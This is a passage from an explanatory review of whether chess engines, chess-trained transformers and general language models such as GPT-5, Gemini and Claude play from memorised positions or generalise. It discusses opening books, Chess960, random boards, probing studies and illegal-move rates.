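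The match against the book was the least convincing of these tests. Pohl pointed out in *Alphazero news* (2018), a forum discussion, that Brainfish by default always plays the same book move in a given position. To avoid repeating games, Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero choose its opening moves with a little randomness, which led to some extra losses. A book that varied its moves would have been a better test.

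The additional matches make it hard to argue that AlphaZero won only because of the openings, but they don't show how much familiar openings helped it. One hobbyist tester estimated that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles, performed about 100 Elo points worse from a varied set of eight-move openings than from those DeepMind had picked. This is a single informal estimate, but it is consistent with TCEC's remark about neural networks and their favourite lines.

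### A removable book, fixed positions and paired games

Removing an engine's opening book lets testers know that its moves come from its search and evaluation. Starting games from a fixed set of positions keeps the engines from steering towards positions they know, and keeps testers from selecting convenient games. The engines play each position twice, with colours swapped, so that an opening's bias towards one colour isn't mistaken for a difference in strength.

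AlphaZero had no separate opening book to remove, and neither does any other player whose memory and skill are stored in the same network. Testers can still give such a player fixed positions and paired games, but they can't tell from these how much of its strength comes from having seen similar positions before. Testing a conventional engine without a book on the same positions can help, because its results show how much harder the unfamiliar positions are in themselves.

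## Where does a language model's memorised chess end?

A language model, like AlphaZero, has no separate opening book that a tester could delete. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both its recall of the Ruy López and its moves in an unfamiliar endgame. Its training text contains whole games as well as openings, so it may have memorised a famous game to the last move even though the players left opening theory at move 10.

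The closest equivalent to deleting the book is to train the model twice, with and without certain examples, and compare the two copies. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) point out that retraining large models this way takes too much compute. Anyone testing an existing language model therefore has to estimate what it has seen.

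### Four degrees of familiarity

A position is most familiar to a model when the training text contained the exact sequence of moves that led to it. The model can then continue the text, as with the Ruy López, without knowing anything about the board. More positions become familiar in this way as new games appear online. Gukesh's 9.Qb1 had apparently never been played before, but a model trained on text collected after the match may have seen that game through to move 34.

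In the second case, the position is in the model's training data, but the order of moves that led to it is not. An example is Kasparov's 1.d3 game against Deep Blue, which reached an English Opening position by an unusual route. The usual and unusual routes are different texts to a language model that receives games as lists of moves, and it can connect them only by working out where the pieces stand.

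Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, tested whether the moves leading to a position affect how well a model plays from it. He gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, puzzles from real Lichess games, first with the moves of the actual game and then with the moves of an absurd but legal game that a program had constructed to reach the same position. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd games. Because the positions were identical, their difficulty can't explain the drop. Carlini suggests that the model may have predicted weaker moves because games like that usually involve weak players, or that the odd moves may have made it lose track of the pieces.

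In the third case, a new position has a familiar structure. For example, a castled king may stand behind three unmoved pawns when an enemy rook can reach the back rank. That exact position may not be in any database, but the mate that follows appears in thousands of games and most beginners' manuals. A model can reuse the pattern, much as a human expert uses chunks.

Finally, the model may have seen nothing relevant except the rules being applied. The boards on which Pleiss and colleagues placed pieces at random come close to this, but even very strange games contain something familiar. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) compared ten million human games with 10,000 games of random legal moves, identifying each move by its start square, end square and any promotion. All 1,968 different moves in the random games also occurred in the human games.

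These degrees aren't sharply separated. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, acknowledges that researchers have no clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation. The distinctions are still useful for judging a test. For example, a database search by position can't distinguish the first degree from the second, and it doesn't detect the third.

### Does a new position rule out memory?

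Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, argued that a model's chess skill can extend beyond what it has memorised. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games, used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move, and trained networks to predict those estimates. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast games against humans. Nearly every new game soon reaches positions missing from the training data, and they concluded that this "rules out memorization as a possible explanation". Carlini made a similar point informally about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played well in a few dozen games that reached positions he said had never occurred online.

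Ruoss and colleagues could check the overlap because they built the training set themselves. Of 62,829 different positions from 1,000 games played in another month, 14.7% were in the training set, mostly from very early in the game. Among the starting positions of 10,000 chess puzzles, the figure was 1.33%. The 14.7% figure understates how often a player meets a position from the training set, because the researchers counted each position only once, even the initial position, which occurs in all 1,000 games.

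Even so, the network solved more than 95% of the puzzles, so exact lookup can explain very little of its success. The network also has only 270 million adjustable numbers, one for every 57 of the 15.3 billion move evaluations in its training set, so it must have condensed what it learned into something more general than a lookup table.

The overlap figures count only identical positions, so the argument doesn't rule out that a model reuses patterns from similar ones. Moving one pawn from h2 to h3 can make a position new to every database without changing the best move. To rule out such reuse, a tester would have to measure how similar each test position is to the closest positions in the training set.

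In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a small model, KinGPT, on 13.3 million puzzle positions and their best moves, after removing every position that appeared in the test. The model found a correct move in 81.7% of positions from a set of checkmate puzzles. A second version, trained on positions from Stockfish's games against weaker copies of itself, scored 2.2%. Tang attributes the high scores of such models largely to pattern-matching. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first version had about 244 times as many positions to learn from. But the first version's score does show that a model can still benefit from familiarity with a particular kind of position when the test contains no duplicates from its training data.

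Another reason not to apply the argument of Ruoss and colleagues to language models is that they removed duplicates from their training data, and with them most of what would have formed the network's opening book. Training went through the data fewer than three times, so even the most common opening positions appeared only a handful of times. When they restored the natural frequencies for a smaller network, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A language model's training text probably repeats the main openings very many times, which gives the model far more opportunity to memorise them outright.

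### A public database in place of the book

Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games to estimate where memorised chess might end. At each turn they picked one of Stockfish's three highest-rated moves, then looked up the resulting position in the Lichess Masters database. They counted a position as covered if it was in the database or had at most seven pieces left. They included the second condition to account for tablebases, computer-generated tables that give the correct result for every position with so few pieces.

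Coverage started high and fell quickly. It reached its lowest point around move 30, when about 20 pieces remained, and began to rise again around move 49.

The late rise comes entirely from the tablebase rule, so it reflects positions that a computer has solved but that a language model may never have seen written down. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each position occurs only once in a tablebase, so even a model trained on one would have had little exposure to any given ending, which is why they chose their familiar positions from the opening. The early decline is better evidence, although 50 games is a small sample, and a player picking at random among an engine's top three moves may leave human theory sooner than a master would.

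The database is also only a stand-in for the training text, and it may be wrong in either direction. A position that masters have reached 1,000 times is very likely to appear in a large collection of web text, though nobody outside the company can confirm it. A position's absence from the database is weaker evidence that it is missing from the training text. Ruoss and colleagues took nearly four times as many games from a single month of Lichess as the whole Masters collection holds. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a large collection of chess material from the internet that includes 3 million games between engines, and reports that most of the Lichess players in it are rated between 1000 and 2000. Beginners often fall for the four-move Scholar's Mate and masters rarely do, so a database of masters' games makes it look much rarer than it is.

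Pleiss and colleagues argue that such errors would make their results conservative. If some "unfamiliar" positions were in the training data, the model would do better on them and the measured gap would shrink. The argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that seeing a position never makes a model play it worse.

A model that replies from memory will probably play well in openings that masters play often, since the recorded replies are mostly good. That assumption is less safe in strange positions, where the recorded play may be poor. Carlini found that it fails in the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White plays 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 and brings the king out for no reason. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered 2...Ke7, one of the worst replies available, presumably because people who meet the Bongcloud often copy the king move.

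Counting the games that contain a position also ignores the format in which those games were recorded, so the count overstates how familiar a FEN prompt is to a model whose training data included the position only in move lists.

### What is known about chess in training data

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) gives the clearest disclosure of a model's chess training data. According to an appendix, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI notes that these games record the moves people played, which were not always the best ones. When it tested models on puzzles, it supplied the full list of moves leading to each position, to match the format of the training data.

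The appendix doesn't give the number of games or their source. The rating filter would have removed most beginners' games, so a database of masters' games is a somewhat better match for GPT-4 than for a model trained on unfiltered Lichess data. The filter would not have removed articles and forum posts about beginners' traps. The disclosure covers only GPT-4, and OpenAI may have changed the mixture for later models.

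Outsiders can also estimate the amount of chess in a model's training data from its output. A model prompted with only the marker that separates documents generates the kinds of text to which it assigns high probability. The post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that chess games made up 4% of such samples from OpenAI's davinci-002 and 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002. The code, *Fraction chess* (rgreenblatt, 2023), draws 6,400 short samples and searches them for strings typical of chess, such as "O-O".

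These figures are shares of documents. Chess games are short, so the post estimates that they make up perhaps 1% or less of the text. It also suggests that OpenAI may have added extra chess in a later stage of training, in which case the original data would have contained less chess.

Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, suggested that the games in GPT-4's training data explained why only OpenAI's models then played chess well. The timing fits, but OpenAI's models differed from their rivals in many other ways. Pleiss and colleagues found that by early 2026 models from Google and Anthropic were also playing well in common opening positions.

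Willison also describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight that make it harder to estimate what a model has memorised. GPT-4o, a conversational model, played badly when simply asked for a move. With the same weights, it played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct once Dynomight gave it three worked examples and had it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing one. A model can therefore appear to have run out of chess knowledge when the prompt did not elicit it.

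### Counting in open training data

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count what a model has seen. Wang and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile, and, for some tasks, for OLMo, which was trained on a larger collection called Dolma. They studied trivia questions, general-knowledge exams, translation and school mathematics, but not chess.

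Their method starts by pairing phrases in a question with related phrases in its answer. For each pair they compute

P = number of documents containing both phrases / number of occurrences of the question phrase

and then check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the answers for which P is higher. A strong correlation suggests that the model is reproducing the frequencies in its training data.

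The correlation was strongest for trivia, at more than 0.35 for three-word phrases, and grew with the size of the model. For translation and mathematics it was not statistically significant. Yet performance generally improved on all four tasks when the training data contained more related material, at least in the larger models. So related examples can help a model even when its answers don't track how often those examples appear, as one would expect if the model had learned something general from them. The mathematics result deserves less weight, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

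The same approach could work for chess. A researcher could take the Ruy López games in an open collection, count how often each reply occurs, and compare those shares with the model's probabilities. A close match alone would be weak evidence that the model relies on frequency, because good moves also tend to be popular. A better test would use positions where the most common recorded move is a mistake. A model that relies on frequency will repeat the mistake, as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did in the Bongcloud, while one that works out its moves should avoid it.

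The findings of such a study would apply mainly to the open models themselves, because the strongest systems have had far more training, on undisclosed data, and may rely on memory to a different extent.

### Models that keep track of the board

Several studies have found that networks trained on move lists learn to track where the pieces are, which they would not need to do if they only continued familiar strings of moves.

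*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) used a notation that gives each move as a start square and an end square, such as e2e4. If the text stops after a start square, the model has to supply a legal end square, so it must in effect know which piece stands on the start square and what blocks its path. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, concludes that such models can track the board with enough training data. With less data, giving them information about the board during training helped.

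Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined the internal activity of a network trained on game records, mainly using probes, which are small separate programs trained to read a particular fact from that activity. The probes could recover the contents of the squares and an estimate of the players' skill.

An internal board is as useful for recalling moves as for calculating them. A program using a Polyglot book must identify the position before it can look up a stored move. Similarly, a language model that tracks where the pieces stand can recognise a memorised position after an unusual move order, so it can recall by position as well as by exact move sequence. Tracking the board is also the first step in any real calculation. These results are sometimes taken as evidence against memorisation, but they don't show whether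 the model goes on to recall a move or calculate one.

How well a network tracks the board also depends on how familiar the games are. Walker and Lyons trained four kinds of network, using only human games, to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. They then tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games averaged about 328 plies, against 69 for the human games, so the researchers also cut them to matching lengths. The largest networks made an error in at most 1 in 2,000 positions from human games, but in between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 30 positions from random games of the same length, although the rules for updating the board are identical. On the full-length random games, even the best network got nearly a fifth of the positions wrong.

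Both of Carlini's explanations for the halved puzzle score are therefore plausible. Karvonen's network estimated the players' skill, which a model would need to do to imitate weak players after absurd moves. Walker and Lyons's networks lost track of the board more often when the moves were strange. Finding out which happened in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would require probing its internal board while it read the absurd games, and only OpenAI has the access to do that.

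## What happens to models trained on chess when the positions are new?

Researchers who train their own chess networks know every position in the training data, so they can remove one kind of position before training and then test the network on that kind. Testers of commercial language models have to guess what the model has seen. The chess networks are small and can only play chess, which limits what they show about chatbots.

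In most of the tests, the networks still followed the rules in unfamiliar positions but played worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because that depends on how the researchers scored the moves and which opponents the networks faced.

### A small network loses 515 rating points

Ruoss and colleagues ran an early test in 2024, using networks that play the legal move with the best predicted evaluation, without searching ahead. The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, earned a Lichess rating of 2054 at blitz (games lasting a few minutes), almost entirely against other programs. At Chess960 it reached only 1539. A player rated 515 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.05 points per game. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change from standard chess was too great for their models.

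The network probably did get much worse, but 515 points is an unreliable measure of how much. Lichess rates blitz and Chess960 separately, so the two ratings come from different groups of opponents, and a change of opponents can move a rating just as far. In standard chess, the largest network in the same study was rated 2299 against programs and 2895 against humans, a gap of 596 points.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape because the network plays aimlessly when it is winning easily. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. And since humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, their ratings may not be on the same scale.

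Chess networks have improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

### Boards that could not have been in the training data

The most thorough test of a chess network on new positions is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a network with 270 million parameters on 525 million positions from the dataset published by Ruoss and colleagues. The network reads a position as a FEN string and outputs a move. They trained it to predict the move that Stockfish 16 preferred in each position.

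Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted. In some, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens. In others, a player had two bishops on same-coloured squares. The researchers could then be sure the network had never seen such a board.

They tested the network on those two kinds of position, on puzzles with the same peculiarities, and on starting positions with a shuffled back rank. They also built boards with two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights for White, and only a king for Black. The table shows how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched the choices of a newer version, Stockfish 17.

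| Test positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.50% | 87.17% | 96.88% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.30% | 79.48% | 94.24% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.60% | 67.70% | 84.81% | 92.93% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.20% | 30.49% | 39.53% | 43.12% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.60% | 30.60% | 45.54% | 50.46% |
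| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% | 52.24% | 88.80% |
| Starting positions shuffled without Chess960's restrictions | 97.00% | 22.80% | 49.90% | 84.60% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.20% | 2.00% | 3.70% | 13.80% |

The network still usually followed the rules in the new positions. Nothing in the software forces it to play a legal move, and it chooses from 1,968 possible outputs, only a few dozen of which are legal in a typical position. Even the 90.2% rate of legal moves on the knights-and-rooks boards is far higher than guessing could achieve. In the 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces, it made four illegal moves, all of which moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king to check. There were 342 positions with a pinned piece, so it nearly always handled pins correctly too.

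But small error rates add up over a game. In full games, the network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess and 99.36% of the time in Chess960. If the errors are spread evenly, about 3% of 40-move games would contain at least one illegal move in standard chess, and about 23% in Chess960.

### Why the network agrees with Stockfish less often

Agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position offers as well as on skill, so the fall from 56.3% to 22.73% doesn't necessarily show a collapse in skill. If five moves are about equally good, a strong player will often pick a different one from Stockfish without playing any worse. On 100 ordinary positions, the version of Stockfish used to judge the network chose the same move as the version that had supplied the training answers only 63 times, so the network's 56.3% is very good by that standard.

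The puzzles show the effect of having only one good move. Lichess selects puzzles in which every move except the solution is considerably worse, unless several moves give checkmate. The network agreed with Stockfish almost as often on puzzles with promoted pieces as on ordinary puzzles, but only about 30% of the time on unselected game positions with the same unusual features. Both sets of boards are unfamiliar in the same way, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the low figure. Many of the unselected positions probably offer several good moves, as when a side with three queens wins whatever it plays.

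At the start of a Chess960 game, White has at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that about 12 are realistic, because players rarely begin by moving a pawn one square. Picking one of those 12 at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 8% of the time and one of its top ten about 83% of the time. The network's 88.8% in the top ten is therefore only slightly better than chance.

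In 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions (72%), the network played d4 or c4, both standard first moves in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose one of those two in 28% of the positions and used a much wider range of pawn moves. The network seems to have carried its usual first moves over to positions where they often don't fit. But it did take some account of the new arrangements, since its moves matched Stockfish's roughly twice as often as the 12% or so expected if its choices had been unrelated to where the pieces stood.

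On the knights-and-rooks boards, the network's choices were close to random. By a rough estimate, White has 70 legal moves on a typical board of this kind, so a random move would match Stockfish's first choice between 1% and 2% of the time and be among its top ten about 14% of the time. But White's advantage is so large that many moves should win. Average centipawn loss would have been a better measure for all these positions, because a move that is almost as good as the best one adds very little to it.

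*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, describes the same pattern of results but is more cautious about what the network can do. It calls the network's strategic reasoning "more limited" than its grasp of the rules, and its title no longer includes "compositionality", the ability to recombine known rules in new situations.

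### Weaker against Stockfish, but not on Lichess

Full games avoid the problem of equally good moves, since only the result counts. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against the five lowest of Stockfish's 21 skill levels, which weaken the engine by adding noise to its search. Each pair of players met 100 times. In the ratings below, the average for each tournament is zero.

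| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| The network | 88 | −110 |

The network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating fell by between 224 and 253 points, depending on which Stockfish level it is measured against. The gaps between the Stockfish levels hardly changed, so they are a reasonably steady baseline. The drop is close to the roughly 200 points that human specialists lose outside their own openings, although that figure comes from tests of recall and problem-solving, not from games.

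In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the loss arose in the positions that followed, even though the pieces had had time to leave their odd starting squares. The standard games began from well-known openings in a chess encyclopaedia, so the comparison changes both the starting arrangement of the pieces and how familiar the openings are. Games of standard chess from level but rarely played positions would help to separate the two effects.

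The drop disappeared on Lichess, where the network's rating was 1550 at bullet (very fast standard chess) and 1571 at Chess960, each with a margin of about 50 points. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish plays both games the same way, by searching, while humans rely much more on familiar patterns and memorised openings. Like the network, humans can't use their memorised openings in Chess960.

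If the network were 240 points weaker at Chess960 and its human opponents were 200 points weaker, its rating would fall by only 40 points, which is within the margin of error.

This explanation is plausible, but the Lichess figures are poor evidence for it. Humans played only 14% of the network's bullet games and 57% of its Chess960 games. Its opponents' average rating was 1572 at bullet and 2041 at Chess960, and these ratings come from separate lists. The Chess960 figures also look inconsistent, because by the Elo formula the network's 30% score against opponents rated 2041 implies a rating of about 1890, not 1571.

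A mixture of very strong programs and ordinary humans could account for this. If the humans averaged 1540 and the programs 2700, for example, the overall average would be about 2040, and a player rated 1571 could expect to score about 31%, with nearly all its points coming from the humans. Then the Chess960 rating would mainly reflect games against people and the bullet rating games against programs, so their being close is weak evidence of how well the network plays the two games. A better test would have the same people play the network at both games, and would also measure how much the people's own moves get worse in Chess960.

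In Horde, the variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last against Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that can play variants. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Black wins at Horde by capturing every white piece, but a FEN string doesn't encode this change of aim, so the network's results as Black are weak evidence that it can't adapt. White still has to give checkmate, so the network's poor results as White are more informative.

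### When a strange game looks like a weak one

Mészáros and colleagues trained their network only on answers from Stockfish, so it had no weak play to copy, but networks trained on human games see many weak moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen trained two small networks solely to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games, written as PGN.

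The larger network, with 50 million parameters, scored 69.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Chance advantages from the random moves can't explain this drop, because they should pull both players' scores towards 50%. As a check, Karvonen also had two levels of Stockfish play each other. The stronger one scored 81.2% both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves.

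The network may have played badly because bad moves were the right prediction. Carlini suggested the same explanation for how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played after absurd games. Because of this imitation problem, a model trained to predict games may play below its ability when the earlier moves look weak. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen compares the problem to how GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. After a question such as "How do you sporgle a morgle?", a nonsense answer is more likely to follow than a sensible objection.

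Karvonen tested the explanation with a probe trained on the network's internal activity. The probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 about 90.5% of the time. It classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as weak play.

He then tried to change the network's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged its internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and added the difference to the network's activity while it played. After random openings, its score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same adjustment raised its score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The adjustment therefore seems to have restored an ability that the random moves had suppressed, rather than making the network stronger in general.

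By the Elo formula, the random moves originally lowered the network's rating by about 420 points. With the adjustment on in both conditions, the difference is about 215 points, so imitation seems to explain roughly half the drop. Karvonen is unsure what explains the rest. His method was crude, and a better one might have recovered more of the lost strength. The network may also have played worse because the positions were so unlike its training games, or because it lost track of some of the pieces, as the networks Walker and Lyons tested did in games of random moves.

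The imitation problem arises only if a model can infer how good the players are and was trained to match them. A network that reads only a FEN string and has always learned Stockfish's move as the correct one meets neither condition in the usual way, so the loss of about 240 points at Chess960 probably has another cause. For a model that reads move lists, a tester can't distinguish inability from imitation from results alone.

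### Too few positions to learn from

A network may also fail in new positions because it never learned enough chess. This makes Tang's KinGPT experiment, which used networks with 25 million parameters, hard to interpret. The version trained on Stockfish's games scored 2.2% on checkmate puzzles, compared with 81.7% for the version trained on puzzles, but it had only 54,681 positions to learn from.

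The games version was also trained on each position more than 6,000 times, compared with about 500 times for the puzzle version, and such repetition encourages a network to memorise its examples. These estimates assume roughly 70 characters per example, with training running for 25 billion characters on the games and 500 billion on the puzzles.

Ruoss and colleagues had already run into this problem with more data. Their networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, or about 590,000 positions, doing well on training examples at the expense of new ones. The games version of KinGPT had more than 7 million parameters and less than a tenth as many training positions.

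Another sign that the games version had learned too little is that it made a legal move in only 28.3% of the puzzle positions, compared with 98.5% for the puzzle version. Tang tested both versions only on puzzles, so it isn't clear whether the games version could play ordinary positions. He acknowledges that its failure doesn't discredit other models trained on many more positions from games.

A fairer experiment would train one network on puzzle positions and another on the same number of game positions, then test both networks on both kinds. The study of players who specialised in different openings used this design, so each group faced both familiar and unfamiliar positions.

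Tang's other comparison is more persuasive. The puzzle version beat the basic version of ChessGPT, which scored 27.9% on the same puzzles. ChessGPT is a language model more than 100 times larger and had trained on a wide range of chess material. Since a program that has studied only puzzles can get a high puzzle score, such a score doesn't by itself show broader chess ability, even if none of the test positions appeared in training.

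### Do chess concepts carry over to Chess960?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied how new positions affect the internal activity of the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues. They asked whether this activity reflects ideas that human players use, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a square in the opponent's half of the board where a knight stands safely).

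The researchers took standard chess positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as knight outposts. For Chess960, they assembled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by players rated above 2200. They then trained three kinds of probe to detect each concept from the network's activity. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate when tested on Chess960. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best kind of probe fell from 83.60% to 72.36%.

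The paper's abstract reports the drop as 10–20% and attributes it to memorised patterns. The detailed results show smaller drops, from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6 across the six concepts and three kinds of probe. For control of the centre, one kind of probe did almost as well in Chess960 as in standard chess.

The drop may also come from the probes rather than the network. A probe trained on standard positions can learn that outposts usually occur on certain squares next to certain pieces, and then fail when the pieces stand elsewhere, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games. Lomasov and colleagues trained some probes on Chess960 alone, and these did no better on the whole. But they had only 240 positions to train on, so weak results were likely anyway.

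The probes worked best on the network's early layers, where its activity is still close to the raw description of the board. In the late layers, which are closer to the choice of a move, accuracy was often between 50% and 65%, in standard chess as well. A probe may be able to work out the concept on its own from the early layers' information about where the pieces stand. The study therefore gives some evidence that the network's internal activity differs between the two games, but it doesn't show that the network plays worse because it lacks the concepts.

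### A language model with an engine inside

Some chess-playing models owe their skill to a part that somebody else trained. Queen, which Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released in October 2026, writes out a move and the reasons for it, and has a rating of 2697. It consists of a small general-purpose language model, SmolLM3-3B, joined to a network from Leela Chess Zero. The Leela network reads the board, and a set of connecting layers lets the language model use the result as it writes. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the ratings from the Princeton paper:

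| System | Elo |
|---|---|
| The Leela network alone | 2987 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| The language model without the Leela network | 514 |

Without the Leela network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Under the Elo formula, a player who loses every game could be any distance below its opponents, so the exact figure of 514 means little. Queen's rating also comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines, and could easily be wrong by 100 points. Neither uncertainty could explain a gap of more than 2,000 points, so the chess skill clearly depends on the Leela network.

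Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of further training. Novaknown attributes much of the rise to the language model and the connecting layers learning to use what the Leela network supplied.

Removing a component from Queen shows where its skill comes from, which testing it on new positions could not do. If Queen played Chess960 well, the result would mostly show how well the Leela network plays when the starting pieces are shuffled, and a tester who didn't know Queen contained that network might credit the language model.

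## What happens to general language models as positions become less familiar?

General language models handle common openings well, but their moves get worse as positions become less familiar. On boards with randomly placed pieces, they suggest many illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues found this pattern with 1,500 positions in three classes. Their appendix shows that many of these illegal moves occur because the side to move on the random boards is often in check.

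### Three classes of 500 positions

To collect common openings, a program started from the initial position and worked outwards one ply at a time, covering shallow positions before deeper ones. It kept every position that met the 1,000-game threshold in the Lichess Masters database, abandoned any line that fell below it, and stopped when it had 500 positions. Both sides still have almost all their material in these positions, so hardly any come after a capture. The familiar class therefore tests the first few moves of a game, where even a random legal move loses only about 100 centipawns on average.

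For the middle class of positions, a program played ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position and rejected any resulting position that was in the Lichess database. These positions keep most of the pieces and some of the structure of an opening.

For the random boards, a program placed the two kings anywhere and then picked up to ten more pieces for each side. Relative to the other pieces, it picked pawns half as often as a random draw from a chess set would, because much of what players recognise in a position is its pawn structure. It rejected boards that were already checkmate or stalemate, or that were in the database.

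The researchers warned each model in the prompt that an illegal move counted as a failed attempt. They applied the same 1,000-centipawn penalty to illegal moves and to answers from which their script couldn't extract a move.

### Results for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

The table gives the average centipawn loss in each class, with the percentage of illegal moves in brackets. (Some of the GPT-5 entries are calculated from other figures in the paper.)

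| Model | Common openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 (3%) | 493 (29%) | 846 (70%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 (0%) | 72 (0%) | 299 (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0%) | 207 (8%) | 729 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 35 (2%) | 434 (17%) | 830 (72%) |
| Leela Chess Zero, two seconds a move | 4 (0%) | 18 (0%) | 54 (0%) |

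Every model did worst on the random boards. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves on these boards were no better than random legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that language models rely on patterns tied to familiar positions and lack a robust understanding of chess that carries over to unfamiliar ones.

Newer models have since replaced all three language models, which ran at their lowest reasoning setting except in the second row. The reasoning setting matters a great deal in chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, rates models by their results in whole games against one another and against engines of known strength. It assigns a rating of 400 to a player that picks legal moves at random.

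| Model | Rating at lowest reasoning setting | Rating at medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 201 | 1085 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 1866 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 1174 |

Some of these ratings are based on very few games (nine and five for Claude), but the differences are too large to be due to chance. At the settings used for most of the experiment, all three models rank below the random mover. One reason is that a second illegal attempt at the same move loses the game, which can't happen to the random mover. So most of the centipawn losses in the table were measured at settings that suppress much of the models' chess ability.

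### Most of GPT-5's illegal moves come in check

The side to move is in check in 270 of the 500 random boards (54%), compared with 17 of the positions after random moves (3.4%) and two of the common openings (0.4%). The imbalance arose because the program that built the random boards rejected any board where the side that had just moved was in check, as the rules require, but did not limit checks to the side about to move.

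A player in check must move the king to safety, block the attack or capture the attacker. This rules out most otherwise legal moves, so a model that overlooks the check will nearly always play an illegal move.

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 gave an illegal move on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check. On the other random boards its rate was apparently 0.9%, the lowest that Pleiss and colleagues report for any model. That is about 59 illegal moves in check and two elsewhere, so nearly all of its illegal moves were failures to deal with check. If checks had been as rare on the random boards as in the openings, about 1% of its moves on the random boards would have been illegal instead of 12%.

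The weaker models also made illegal moves when they were not in check, though in-check boards account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. When Pleiss and colleagues excluded positions in check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% on random boards. Unfamiliarity, or something that goes with it, made GPT-4o break the rules more often even when it was not in check.

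Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that much of the increase reflects models missing a check or failing to answer it. They still regard illegal moves as the firmer evidence, because testing a move against the rules takes a limited number of steps and gets no harder on a random board. That is true of testing a single move, but the model has to find a legal one, which is harder when only three or four exist than when thirty do.

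The experiment can't show whether the models handle check well in familiar positions, since the openings include only two positions in check. In the middle class, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning broke the rules in 11 of the 17 in-check positions (64.7%), compared with 27.5% of the rest. The sample is very small, but it suggests that check gives the model trouble on boards that look much more like real chess.

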